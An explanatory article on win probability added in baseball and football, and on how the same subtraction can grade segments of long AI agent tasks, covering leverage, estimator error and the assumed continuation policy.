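# Grading segments of long AI agent tasks by changes in the estimated chance of success

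## What does it mean to credit a play by its change in win probability?

Win probability added (WPA) is a statistic that credits a play in a game with the change it makes in a team's estimated chance of winning. Analysts compute it mainly for baseball and American football. They estimate the team's chance just before and just after the play, then subtract the first number from the second. The same method works for an AI agent's long task, such as repairing a fault in a large program. Each stretch of work gets credit for the change in the estimated chance of success between its start and its end.

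On September 22, 1969, the San Francisco Giants were tied 2–2 in San Diego in the seventh of nine innings. They had a runner on first base and nobody out when Willie Mays came to bat. An average visiting team would win 56.05 percent of the time from that position. Mays hit his 600th career home run, which scored the runner and himself and made it 4–2. From there, an average visiting team would win 83.45 percent of the time. Mays earned the difference, +0.274, or a little over a quarter of a win. Mike Corkins, who threw the pitch, received −0.274.

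### The Mills brothers' table

The figures come from Eldon and Harlan Mills's *Player Win Averages* (1970), which introduced the method. The book prints the first chance as 56.5 percent, but its own formula gives 56.05. Pete Palmer, a statistician who later rebuilt their table, writes in *Player Win Averages (1946-2015)* (2016) that Eldon was a retired Air Force colonel who knew data processing and Harlan was a professor who advised IBM on mathematics. The brothers objected that ordinary statistics count a home run the same whether it turns a game around or comes when the team is six runs behind with an inning to play. By their count, only about 20 things commonly happen on a play, such as a single, a walk or a strikeout, but any of them can happen in nearly 8,000 situations, each a combination of inning, score, outs and runners on base.

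They needed to estimate the chance of winning from each of those situations. First they recorded every play of a major-league season, about 155,000 in all, on a scorecard they had designed to note the situation before and after. From these records they calculated how often one situation led to another, such as how often a team with one out and a runner on first had runners on first and third on the next play. A computer then simulated thousands of games from each situation, using those frequencies to draw each play. The share of games won became the entry in the table. In games simulated from the first pitch, each team won half. If the first batter made an out, the home team won 50.2 percent, and if he hit a double, the visitors won 55.9 percent.

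Bobby Thomson's 1951 home run, which won the New York Giants the National League championship, came when his team's chance of winning was much lower. The Giants, playing at home, were two runs behind in the last half of the ninth inning, with one out and two runners on base. The home team won only 264 of 1,000 simulated games from that position. The home run won the game, raising the chance from 0.264 to 1, so Thomson earned +0.736.

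The brothers found percentages awkward and used points instead, with 0 for an even game, +1,000 for a home win and −1,000 for a win by the visitors. Certain defeat and certain victory are therefore 2,000 points apart. In the book, Mays's home run is worth 548 points and Thomson's is worth 1,472.

Palmer pointed out that a thousand simulated games still leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, and in the 1970s he wrote a program that calculated the chances in such a table directly, working backwards from two outs in the last half of the ninth. If the home team is one run behind when that half-inning begins, its chance of winning is the probability that it scores two or more runs, plus half the probability that it scores exactly one, since one run only ties the game. For the major leagues of 2000 to 2006, those probabilities were 13.69 and 15.58 percent, according to Baseball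 Player Won-Loss Records' *Win Probabilities and Their Role in Constructing Player Won-Lost Records*, so the team's chance of winning was 21.48 percent. The chances for each earlier half-inning follow from those for the next one.

Every entry in the Mills table deliberately describes average teams, although Mays was far from an average hitter. If the table gave each batter the chances that fit his own record, his good and bad plays would cancel out, and every batter would look exactly average. Baseball Player Won-Loss Records gives this reason for treating all players alike. So an estimate of the chance of winning always contains an assumption about who plays on from that point. The assumed player or agent is called the continuation policy, which in the Mills table is two average teams.

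The subtraction gives a play's value, but a separate rule assigns that value to players, and these rules vary. Mills and Mills gave the batter and pitcher equal and opposite amounts, but charged the fielder when he made an error. Palmer charged the pitcher even for fielders' errors. In Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats*, a triple that raises a team's chance of winning from 40 to 61 percent gives the batter +0.21 and the pitcher −0.21. Baseball Reference gives fielders no credit or blame, though it acknowledges that they surely deserve some.

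The brothers' season statistic, the player win average, divided the points a player gained by the total of the points he gained and lost. A player who gained 12,000 points and lost 13,000 scored .480, slightly below average. Palmer preferred the net total, gains minus losses, and Baseball Reference also defines WPA as a net total.

### Why the credits add up

Let V stand for the estimated outcome, that is, the estimated probability, given the record so far, that the attempt will end in success. Whatever produces V is the estimator. It may be a table like the Mills brothers', a statistical model, a trained network, a language model acting as judge, or a person. The credit c for any stretch of play is

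c = V(end) − V(start)

Once the attempt is over, V is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Now take a game of n plays. Write V₀ for the estimate before the first play, V₁ for the estimate after it, and so on up to Vₙ, the result. The credits sum to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

When the changes are added, each estimate between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total, called a telescoping sum, equals the final result minus the starting estimate.

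We can check that the points add up using the half-inning of Mays's home run. The score was level when it began, and by the table the Giants had a 0.50 chance of winning. The seven Giants who batted earned +121, +548, +42, −40, +45, −53 and −52 points, for a total of 611. Their team's chance of winning rose to 0.8055 by the end of the half-inning, which is also a gain of 611 points.

If each team starts a game with a 0.5 chance of winning, the winning team's credits must add up to +0.5 and the losing team's to −0.5, but the split between batting and pitching can vary. In Palmer's example of a poorly pitched game, the winners' batters earn +0.9 and the losers' batters earn +0.4. The losers' batting gains count as −0.4 for the winners' pitchers, so the winning team's total is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

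The starting estimate is partly a matter of choice. Home teams in the major leagues win about 54 percent of their games. Starting them at 0.54 would leave the players on a winning home team only 0.46 to share instead of 0.5, and would in effect credit the ballpark with the difference. Baseball Player Won-Loss Records starts both teams at 0.5 because players tend to play better at home and, in its view, should get credit for the improvement.

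The same cancellation applies when stretches of play are merged. If one stretch runs from V₀ to V₁ and the next from V₁ to V₂, together they earn V₂ − V₀, the sum of their separate credits. Mills and Mills give the example of a pitcher who takes a five-run lead into the ninth inning, when his team has a 99 percent chance of winning. He earns +0.01 whether he retires three batters in a row or gives up four runs, lets the chance fall to about even, and then gets the last out.

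Suppose instead that the manager changes pitchers during the trouble. The starter leaves with the chance of winning at 68 percent. The first reliever walks in a run, which lowers it to 24 percent, and a second reliever gets the last two outs. Their credits are −0.31, −0.44 and +0.76. These still sum to +0.01, but they now show the large swings within the inning. The analyst's choice of boundaries greatly affects the individual credits without changing their total. Likewise, an error in one of the intermediate estimates shifts credit between the segments on either side of it but does not change the total.

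### Long agent tasks

In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action, such as a web search or a command to run, reads what comes back, and chooses again. A long agent task takes many such actions before anyone can check the result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion for completion, for instance that the agent has resolved a reported bug. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with the agent's actions and what the environment returned. A segment is a consecutive part of a trajectory that a grader, human or model, scores as one unit.

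An agent's work on a long coding task may be graded by a single result. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that decide whether a fix works. The runs averaged 61 steps, but the tests gave each run only a pass or fail at the end. Chen and colleagues found throughout the literature they surveyed that a single pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. A grader cannot trace the result to the starting conditions either, because on many tasks the same agent with the same instructions sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. From this variation, *Divergent Paths* (2026) concludes that something along the path decides the outcome, but the pass/fail result does not show where.

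A grader who gave every step the mark of its run would get many steps wrong. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had experts mark 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or incorrect. Across the four benchmarks they drew on, 4 to 14 percent of the steps in successful runs were incorrect, and 26 to 64 percent of the steps in failed runs were correct. The share of correct steps in failed runs is probably understated, because once an agent had made a mistake, the annotators had to mark every step that depended on it as incorrect until the agent corrected it. A successful run can contain a mistake because a later step offsets it, a possibility that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) includes in its definition of recovery.

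Passing runs also differ from one another, even though the tests give them all the same label. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,136 passing coding runs with other successful solutions of the same tasks. It classed 20.2 percent as ideal and 10.7 percent as "lucky passes", in which the agent reached a working fix, for example, through blind retries or without proper checks. The cut-offs between classes are partly a convention, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

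The same problem arises in training. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) observe in *Knowing When to Ask* that when developers reward an agent only for the final result, a good search and a bad search in the same successful run receive the same reinforcement. They instead train a network to estimate V, the probability of a correct final answer, and apply the baseball subtraction, crediting each segment with V at its end minus V at its start. The real result replaces the last estimate. They also derive the telescoping sum. An agent's trajectory isn't already divided into plays as a baseball game is, so someone has to choose where to cut it. Kumar and colleagues cut where the model finishes writing a tool call and again where it finishes summarising what the tool returned, so a run with K tool calls has 2K + 1 segments. A well-aimed search can then earn positive credit even if a careless reading of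 its results earns negative credit in the same run.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) defines credit for single actions by the same difference. The idea is older than language-model agents. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RUDDER, a 2019 reinforcement-learning method that credited each step with the change in predicted return. Potential-based shaping, which adds to a training reward, has a closely related form.

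Shen and colleagues define V as the probability that this particular agent succeeds if it resumes from a given point with its remaining budget of steps. The starting estimate is the agent's own pass rate on the task. This rate varies between tasks, whereas every baseball game starts at 0.5, so the total credit for a success also varies. The segments of a successful run share a total of 0.05 if the task starts at 0.95, and 0.95 if it starts at 0.05. Tasks near the two ends are common, at least in this sample, where the agent passed all eight attempts on 77 of the 150 tasks and none on 28. For failed runs, Shen and colleagues reverse the subtraction to measure drops in V, which sum to the starting pass rate. Dividing each drop by that rate gives every step a share of the responsibility, and the shares sum to one.

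### Five segments of a coding task

In this invented example, a coding agent works on a user's bug report in five segments. The starting estimate of 0.40 means the agent would pass about 40 of 100 fresh attempts at the task.

| Segment | What the agent does | V at start | V at end | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduces the reported bug | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 2 | Writes a test that exposes a second bug | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
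| 3 | Fixes both bugs | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 |
| 4 | Refactors code that needed no change | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 5 | Submits the work, which passes | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Whole task | | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.60 |

V rises in the first segment because an agent that can reliably trigger a bug has a better chance of fixing it. It falls in the second because the agent now has two bugs to fix instead of the one it seemed to have. The repair raises V the most. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, lowers V slightly because the code was already adequate and the agent may have broken something. The last segment contains almost no work, but V rises by 0.25 because running the tests removes the remaining doubt.

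The five credits sum to 0.60, which is the final result of 1 minus the starting estimate of 0.40. A grader who knew only that the task passed would have to give the repair and the needless refactoring the same mark. A grader who treated the test and the repair as one segment would credit that segment with +0.25, and the fall to 0.45 would be lost, much like the pitcher's bad ninth inning.

If the submission had failed, the last credit would have been −0.75 and the total −0.40. The first four credits would have been the same, provided the estimator used only the record up to each boundary.

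## Why do some moments earn more credit for the same play?

In the coding example, submitting the work took almost no effort but earned +0.25, more than reproducing the bug. In baseball, too, the credit for a play depends on when it happens as well as on what the player did. *Win Expectancy*, by the analyst Tom Tango (writing as Tangotiger), lists the home team's chance of winning for each combination of inning, score, outs and runners, based on major-league scoring from 2010 to 2015. In each row below, the home team's first batter of the inning hits a home run with nobody on base.

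| Situation before the home run | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inning, tied | 0.547 | 0.649 | +0.102 |
| Seventh inning, tied | 0.586 | 0.794 | +0.208 |
| Seventh inning, one run behind | 0.354 | 0.586 | +0.232 |
| Seventh inning, four runs ahead | 0.974 | 0.988 | +0.014 |
| Seventh inning, five runs behind | 0.033 | 0.064 | +0.031 |

The play in every row adds one run to the score. The visitors still have eight turns at bat to recover after a home run in the first inning, but only two after one in the seventh. A team four runs ahead in the seventh would almost certainly have won anyway, so another run changes little. The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added* gives an example with a wider range. A single that scores a runner from second base with two outs in a tied game is worth 0.09 to the home team in the first inning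 and 0.39 in the ninth, when it ends the game.

### Leverage

Leverage is how far the estimated outcome can move at a given moment. Tango turned it into a number, the leverage index, by considering everything that could happen on the next play. The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations, Part 2* gives his formula, which amounts to

leverage index = Σ fᵢ × (size of the change here) / Σ fᵢ × (size of the change in an average situation)

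where fᵢ is how often event i happens. Suppose the visitors are about to bat in the ninth inning of a tied game, with nobody out and nobody on base. These are the changes in the chance of winning, ignoring sign:

| Event | Change here | Average change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 0.063 | 0.026 | 2.4 |
| Walk | 0.082 | 0.028 | 2.9 |
| Single | 0.082 | 0.042 | 2.0 |
| Home run | 0.326 | 0.123 | 2.7 |

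The index for this situation is 2.4, the same as the ratio for an out, because outs are by far the most common event. A walk and a single are worth the same here because both put a runner on first and there is no other runner to advance.

Two earlier measures each considered only one possible outcome, and they could disagree widely. If the visitors then load the bases with nobody out, Doug Drinen's measure rates the situation at 8.4 times the average, based on what the pitcher would gain by allowing no runs. Keith Woolner's measure rates it at 1.04, or about average, based on what the pitcher would lose by allowing exactly one run. Tango's index is 2.9. An average pitcher allows at least one run from there 87.5 percent of the time, so the possibility of allowing none deserves some weight, but not much.

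An average situation has an index of 1. According to FanGraphs' *Get to Know*, 60 percent of situations fall below 1, 10 percent exceed 2, and the scale runs up to about 10. In the 2012 season, The Hardball Times reports, teams that got an out when the index was between 1.5 and 2 went on to win 60 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when it was above 5.

The index describes the situation a player faces, regardless of who created it. The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations* follows Jonathan Papelbon, a Boston relief pitcher, protecting a one-run lead in the last half of the ninth inning. The index was 3.6 when he came in. It fell to 2.8 after his first out and 1.9 after his second, so each out left less at stake on the next batter. Like the Mills table, the calculation assumes average players. With a great pitcher, the starting index would be about 3.45, because his team is already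 more likely to win.

Over a whole game, this can penalise a player for deciding the game early. In April 2005, Alex Rodriguez drove in ten runs, nine of them with three home runs in the first four innings, and the Yankees won 12–4. His WPA for the game was 0.490. That September, David Ortiz of Boston earned 0.584 by tying a game with a home run in the eighth inning and winning it with a single in the ninth. Thress points out in *pWins vs. Win Probability Advancements (WPA)* that the Yankees would have lost 4–2 without Rodriguez's ten runs. Rodriguez's earlier home runs had reduced the WPA he could gain from another one by the time he batted in the fourth inning.

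### Giving each event its average value

The alternative is to give every event of the same type the same credit, equal to its average effect on the chance of winning. Analysts call this a context-neutral value. A home run is then worth about the same in a rout as in a tied ninth inning, and its value varies only with conditions such as whether the ballpark is high-scoring or low-scoring.

Bobby Thomson's 1951 home run shows how large the gap can be. Tom Thress, the economist who compiles Baseball Player Won-Loss Records, calculates values both ways. Thress, in *The 1951 Season as seen through the Prism of Player Won-Lost Records*, puts the context-neutral value at 0.1454 wins, the same as for every other home run hit in that ballpark that year. In context it was worth 0.8878 wins, about six times as much, even though the calculation ignores the championship that depended on the game. (Thress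 rescales the credits within each game, so 0.8878 isn't directly comparable with the +0.736 from the Mills table.)

Ralph Branca, who threw the pitch that Thomson hit for the home run, lost as much credit as Thomson gained. Yet over the whole season, Branca's winning percentage in Thress's system was higher with context (.509) than without it (.474), the opposite of what someone would conclude from that pitch alone.

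The drawback of context-neutral credits is that they no longer add up to the result of the game. In 1951 Ralph Kiner hit 19 home runs in games that his team, the Pittsburgh Pirates, lost. His context-neutral record was 21.8 wins and 15.1 losses, but in context it was 20.6 and 16.4. Thress attributes the difference mostly to weak teammates, who did not score or prevent enough other runs for Kiner's hits to win games.

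As a compromise, some analysts divide the WPA of each play by the leverage index at the time. Baseball Reference explains that a batter with 30 home runs in routs then looks much like a batter with 30 in tied games. Mike Trout led the major leagues on this measure in 2013, although he was ninth in WPA. His biggest hit of the season by WPA was a run-scoring single in the eighth inning of a tied game, but after dividing by leverage, his biggest hit was a first-inning home run.

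### Telling the story and rating the player

The Hardball Times concludes that WPA "measures the story and not the value". It works well for finding the plays that decided a game, or the games worth watching again, but poorly for ranking players, because some get far more high-leverage chances than others. The article makes an exception for relief pitchers, whose job is to perform in such moments, but even for them, one year's total does little to predict the next. The Baltimore Orioles' relievers earned 13.9 wins of WPA in 2012, the most on record. In 2013 they earned 0.42, which ranked 21st.

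If some players had an ability to perform better when more is at stake, as many fans believe, WPA would capture an ability that context-neutral values miss. Analysts call such performance "clutch". They measure it by how much more a player contributed in context than his context-neutral record would predict, then check whether the same players do it again.

In 2018 Pete Palmer and Rob Mains, writing for Baseball Prospectus, applied this test to nearly 9,000 seasons in which a batter came to the plate at least 500 times. They found that 120 players had at least one season in the best 5 percent and at least one in the worst. This doesn't happen with an established skill such as batting average, in which Rod Carew was among the top 5 percent 11 times. Ortiz, whom many consider the greatest clutch hitter of his generation, scored 2.66 standard deviations above average in 2005, 2.25 below in 2007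 and 2.70 below in 2011.

Teams are no more consistent. FanGraphs' *The Most Important Thing About Clutch* compared consecutive seasons back to 1974 and found that a team's clutch batting in one year explained about 1 percent of the variation in the next. Within a season, clutch batting in the first half did not predict clutch batting in the second.

A different test did find a trace of skill. In *Persistence of Clutch Performance*, Thress compared each player's odd-numbered plays with his even-numbered plays from the same season, with 55,629 cases for batters alone. If good timing raised a batter's winning percentage from .500 to .550 on the odd-numbered plays, Thress would expect it to raise his percentage to only .502 on the even-numbered ones. The relationship for batters is statistically significant but explains just 0.05 percent of the variation. It is somewhat stronger for pitchers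 and baserunners.

These findings are compatible. FanGraphs' *Considering High Leverage Performance and Clutch Hitting* notes that a hitter rarely gets even 100 high-leverage turns at bat in a season, far too few to detect an effect that small. Mains also allows that analysts may not yet have found the right definition of clutch. On present evidence, though, almost none of the extra credit a player earns from timing in one season carries over to the next.

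### Dividing the credit for one play

Several people usually take part in a play, but Baseball Reference credits only the batter and the pitcher, except for events on the bases. A runner who steals second gets all the credit for the steal. If two runners advance, the leading one gets all the credit. Baseball Reference acknowledges a strong case for giving the other runner a share but considers the extra complexity too much.

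Sometimes two plays happen at once, such as a strikeout while the runner on first steals second. Baseball Reference treats the strikeout as happening first and credits the runner with the remaining change. The assumed order affects how much credit each play gets. In the bottom of a tied seventh inning, starting with nobody out, the two plays together lower the home team's chance of winning from 0.643 to 0.624 in Tangotiger's table.

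| Order assumed | Batter's credit | Runner's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikeout, then steal | −0.054 | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| Steal, then strikeout | −0.072 | +0.053 | −0.019 |

The total credit is the same in either order because the sum telescopes. But the runner's credit is 50% larger if the steal comes first, and the starting and finishing chances give no reason to prefer one order over the other.

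In *Beyond Player Win Average*, Thress (2012) divides plays more finely. He distributes credit among batters, baserunners, pitchers and fielders in nine steps, assuming at each step that performance in all later steps is average. Suppose a batter hits a ball that average fielders would sometimes catch. In one step, Thress values the ball by how and where it was hit, and assigns that value to the batter and pitcher. The next step accounts for whether the fielders caught it, so they share in the credit or blame. Later steps cover whether a hit became a single or a double, and how far the other runners got.

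This applies the same subtraction within a single play. It separates a well-hit ball from a fielder's failure to reach it, which Baseball Reference's rule cannot do. The analyst still has to set each person's share, since most steps involve at least two people on the same side.

Individual shares can also look absurd even when they add up to the correct total. In the sixth game of the 2011 World Series, David Freese and Lance Berkman of the St. Louis Cardinals earned a combined 1.8 in win probability added (WPA). A winning team's WPA totals 0.5, so the other Cardinals must have earned −1.3. The lead changes let the pair rescue the team repeatedly, and each rescue counted in full. Thress's rescaling, which gives every game the same total to distribute, reduces their combined share to 0.81 net wins on his scale.

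### Leverage and shared work in agent tasks

When the coding agent submitted its work, V stood at 0.75 and could only rise by 0.25 or fall by 0.75. If the estimates are calibrated, so that attempts rated 0.75 succeed 75 percent of the time, the average size of the move is

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

For any starting value p, the average is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The submission therefore had more leverage than you would expect from a routine step, and no other segment in this run moved V by as much as 0.375.

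That leverage depends on how much doubt the agent leaves until the end. Suppose it had run its own thorough tests before submitting, and they had passed and raised V to 0.97. The test run would have earned +0.22 and the submission only +0.03, with the same code and the same total. A grader who wants to know which segments contained good work should not treat the 0.25 as evidence that the submission step was done well, just as Thomson's 0.8878 does not show that he hit six times better on that swing.

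An average value for each type of segment would remove this effect, but it is harder to construct than in baseball, where plays such as "single" and "home run" are classified by their results. "Writes a test" and "submits the work" describe activities, which an agent may do well or badly. With calibrated estimates, the average credit for submitting is zero, because the gains on successful runs cancel the losses on failed ones. Averages for "writes a useful test" would be more informative, but somebody would first have to do most of the grader's job by deciding which tests were useful.

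Unequal opportunities also make total credit a poor basis for comparing agents. An agent given mostly tasks it has a 50% chance of passing can gain up to 0.5 on each of them, while an agent given tasks it nearly always passes can gain almost nothing and lose a lot. Thress's comparison of odd and even plays would be a sensible check here too. If an agent's extra credit in high-leverage segments doesn't recur in other segments of the same kind, it shouldn't count towards a rating.

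A segment's score can reflect the work of several contributors. Segment 3, in which the agent fixed both bugs, earned +0.35. Suppose the agent had started a subagent, a second agent with a narrower job, to find the cause of one bug. Suppose also that the subagent had used a code-search tool, and the user had answered a question about how the program should behave. The +0.35 would then belong to all of them. Giving the main agent all the credit, as Baseball Reference does with its batters, is simple, but it would hide an excellent subagent or an unhelpful tool.

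Cutting the segment at each handover gives a separate credit for each part. If V rose from 0.45 to 0.60 with the subagent's report, to 0.65 with the user's answer and to 0.80 with the finished repair, the credits would be +0.15, +0.05 and +0.15. The subagent's credit would still depend partly on the quality of the search tool and the main agent's instructions. If the report and the answer had arrived together, the grader would also have to assume an order. A report that identifies the faulty function may raise V only slightly until the user has explained what the function should do, so whichever the grader counts second could receive most of the credit.

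## How far do the credits depend on the model behind the estimate?

The subagent's credit depends on the order in which the grader counts the contributions. Like every credit, it also depends on the two estimates being subtracted, and two models can give different estimates for the same position.

In week 10 of the 2023 American football season, the New England Patriots were four points behind the Indianapolis Colts in the third quarter. A team gets four plays, called downs, to advance ten yards, and the Patriots had three yards to go on their fourth down. They could kick a field goal, worth three points, or try to gain the three yards and keep the ball. The analyst Ben Baldwin's model estimated that trying for the three yards gave them a chance of winning 3.6 percentage points higher than kicking did. The model in *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) put the advantage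 at 1.1 percentage points. Both models learned from records of past professional games, and nobody can look up the true figure, because the teams played the game only once.

### Three families of model

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, sort such models into three families. The simplest is a closed formula. Stern's 1994 formula for basketball gives the home team's chance of winning as

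p = Φ( (l + (1 − t)μ) / (σ√(1 − t)) )

where l is the home team's lead, t is the fraction of the game already played, μ is the home team's expected winning margin over a whole game, and σ is the standard deviation of that margin. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If μ is 5 points and σ is 15, a home team leading by 5 at half-time has a 76 percent chance. The formula is easy to use, but scoring does not follow a bell curve closely near the end of a game, and there is no place in it for most other facts about the position.

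The Mills brothers' table was made by simulating game states. Simulation suits baseball, which has distinct plays and only a few important variables. Football is much harder to reduce to a list of states. One person told Brill and colleagues that building a realistic football simulator had taken eight months.

In the third family, statistical fitting, a program learns to estimate the chance of winning from thousands of past positions, each labelled with whether the team went on to win. It needs no description of the rules. Baldwin's model and the Brill model both use XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained to estimate an agent's chance of a correct answer also learned from labelled examples.

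Every play adds new information to a simulation, because it shows where a situation can lead. A statistical fit relies on wins and losses, and each game supplies only one result, however many plays it contains. The simulation's estimates therefore vary less from one dataset to another, but its simplified model of the game can make them wrong in a consistent direction.

### A football game with known answers

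To measure the error in a statistical fit, Brill and colleagues invented a game simple enough to calculate the true chances of winning. In "random walk football", the ball starts in the middle of a field four yardlines long. On each play it moves one yardline left or right, with equal probability. When it reaches an end, one team scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. The game lasts 56 plays, and a coin toss settles a tie.

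You can calculate the true chance of winning by working backwards, as in Palmer's baseball program. Suppose the score is tied before the last play and the ball is one yardline from the end where your team scores. Half the time you score and win, and otherwise a coin toss decides the game, so your chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Brill and colleagues simulated 4,101 games, as many as in their professional football data, and fitted XGBoost to the results. They repeated this 100 times with new games and compared the estimates with the true chances of winning. They also fitted the model to positions that each came from a separate game, so that no two shared a result. The 4,101 full games gave the same accuracy as 2,291 games' worth of these independent positions, which is 56 percent as much data. With half as many full games, the figure fell to 31 percent. Using every play was still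 much better than using one play per game, because the extra plays helped the model learn how positions differ.

The errors were largest early in the game, when big leads are rare and the result is furthest away.

They then tried to put a 90 percent interval around each estimate, a range that should contain the true chance 90 percent of the time. The usual method is the bootstrap, which refits the model on new datasets drawn at random from the old one, with repeats, and measures how much the estimates vary. When they drew individual plays, the intervals contained the true chance only 60 percent of the time. Drawing whole games, and then plays within each game, raised this to 76 percent. They reached 90 percent only by drawing about a third as many games each time, which widened the intervals to an average of 6.3 percentage points. An analyst of real games can't make this adjustment in the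 same way, because it requires knowing the true chances.

Real football has far more possible positions, so Brill and colleagues expect its effective sample size to be even smaller. In agent data, too, many positions share one result. A thousand runs of 61 steps, the average length in Shen and colleagues' coding experiment, contain 61,000 positions but only a thousand results.

### How much to trust a point estimate

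For the Patriots' decision, Brill and colleagues refitted their model to 101 redrawn datasets. The 90 percent interval for the advantage of going for it ran from −4 to +5 points, and the field goal was the better choice in 44 percent of the refitted models. The single estimate of +1.1 did not show this uncertainty, and Baldwin had called going for it a "strong" choice.

They repeated the exercise for every fourth down from 2018 to 2022. The researchers counted a recommendation as confident if at least 83 percent of the refitted models agreed with the original, which happened on 48 percent of the fourth downs. On another 27 percent, fewer than 67 percent of the models agreed. The estimated advantage was under one percentage point in 44 percent of cases, and most of those were uncertain. The researchers conclude that analysts shouldn't penalise a coach for a decision on which the refitted models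 disagree, and the same rule would suit anyone grading an agent.

Some findings held despite the uncertainty. On the confident plays, coaches made the right choice 91 percent of the time when they should have kicked but only 49 percent of the time when they should have gone for it. This supports analysts' long-held view that coaches are too cautious. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they account for the limited number of games but not for errors in the model's design or facts missing from the data, such as which play the coach intended to call.

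### The error in a difference

A credit is the difference between two estimates, so its error depends on how far their errors cancel. Suppose each estimate has an error with standard deviation s, and the two errors have correlation r. The variance of the difference is s² + s² − 2rs², so

error SD of the credit = s√(2(1 − r))

If each estimate has an error SD of s = 0.05 and the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the credit has an error SD of 0.071. The credit's error SD falls to 0.05, the same as a single estimate's, at r = 0.5, and to 0.032 at r = 0.8.

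In the five-segment coding task, fixing both bugs earned +0.35, which is about five times the error SD when r is 0 and eleven times when r is 0.8, so the credit is clearly positive in both cases. The refactoring earned −0.05. That is smaller than the error SD when r is 0 and only 1.6 times as large when r is 0.8, so a grader could not be very confident that the refactoring did harm. The error SD for the submission's credit is 0.05, because the final result has no error.

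Errors in the estimates before and after a segment are likely to be correlated when they have the same cause. If an estimator does not account for a task being unusually hard, both estimates will be too high, and much of the excess will cancel. An estimator that is 0.05 too high at every boundary gives every segment the correct credit except the last, which receives 0.05 too little.

The correlation probably falls as boundaries move further apart. But as long as it stays above zero, the error SD can't exceed s√2, however many steps lie between the boundaries. The credit itself, however, can be larger for a longer segment. With a rough estimator, it is therefore safer to grade a few long segments than many short ones, although merging segments hides the swings inside them, as with the pitcher's ninth inning.

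Errors that grow or shrink as the task goes on don't cancel when one estimate is subtracted from another. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, score unfinished coding runs so that an agent can continue the most promising ones. They compare attempts at the same task and stage, so adding a constant to all the scores at that stage doesn't affect the comparison. But it would change credits calculated by subtracting scores from different stages. The mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the runs' eventual results were the same. Subtracting these scores would give the average run a credit of 0.421 for reaching step 100.

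### Scoring the coding task with another estimator

Suppose an alternative estimator scores the same five segments of the coding task. Its values are also invented.

| Segment | Original V at end | Original credit | Alternative V at end | Alternative credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | | 0.60 | |
| 1. Reproduces the bug | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 2. Writes a test that exposes a second bug | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
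| 3. Fixes both bugs | 0.80 | +0.35 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 4. Refactors code | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 5. Submits, and passes | 1.00 | +0.25 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| Whole task | | +0.60 | | +0.40 |

The refactoring's credit rises from −0.05 to +0.20, the highest of any segment in the run. The repair, which had received more than half of the total credit, drops to +0.10. The agent's actions and the result are the same in both versions.

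The estimators never differ by very much at any one point, but their differences can add up when a credit is calculated. The alternative estimate is 0.10 lower than the original just before the refactoring and 0.15 higher just after it, so it gives the refactoring 0.25 more credit. The total credit also changes, because the estimators start from different values.

Either version could be reasonable. The alternative estimator might have learned from projects where messy fixes often failed later tests, or it might simply give high values to tidy code. The successful result can't show which version is more accurate. The alternative estimates were closer to 1 at four of the five boundaries before the result, but if the submission had failed, those four higher estimates would have been the less accurate ones.

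### The assumed successor

More data can reduce an estimator's errors, but V also depends on the continuation policy, the agent assumed to continue the task from each point. Two estimators that assume different continuation policies can both be exactly right and still give different credits.

If an extremely capable agent took over the coding task after each segment, it would pass from almost any position, including one left by careless work, so V would stay near 1 and every credit would be close to zero. An agent that can hardly program would fail even after someone had reproduced the bug and written the tests, so V would stay near 0 and the credits would again be too close to zero to distinguish good segments from bad ones.

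Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, analysed this effect in mathematics problems. They credit each step of a solution with the change in a successor's chance of reaching the right answer, and call the successor a "prover". One way to make a stronger prover is to let a model try K times and keep the best answer. If a single try succeeds with probability Q, and the model can always recognise a correct answer, the chance of success becomes

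1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ

This formula gives the following credits for two steps, one on a hard problem and one on an easier problem:

| Change in Q | Credit, K = 1 | Credit, K = 4 | Credit, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.201 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.001 |

With 32 tries, the successor almost always solves the easier problem anyway, so a step that doubled the chance of success gets almost no credit. On the hard problem, the same successor makes a small improvement much easier to see. The most informative successor therefore depends on how hard the position is.

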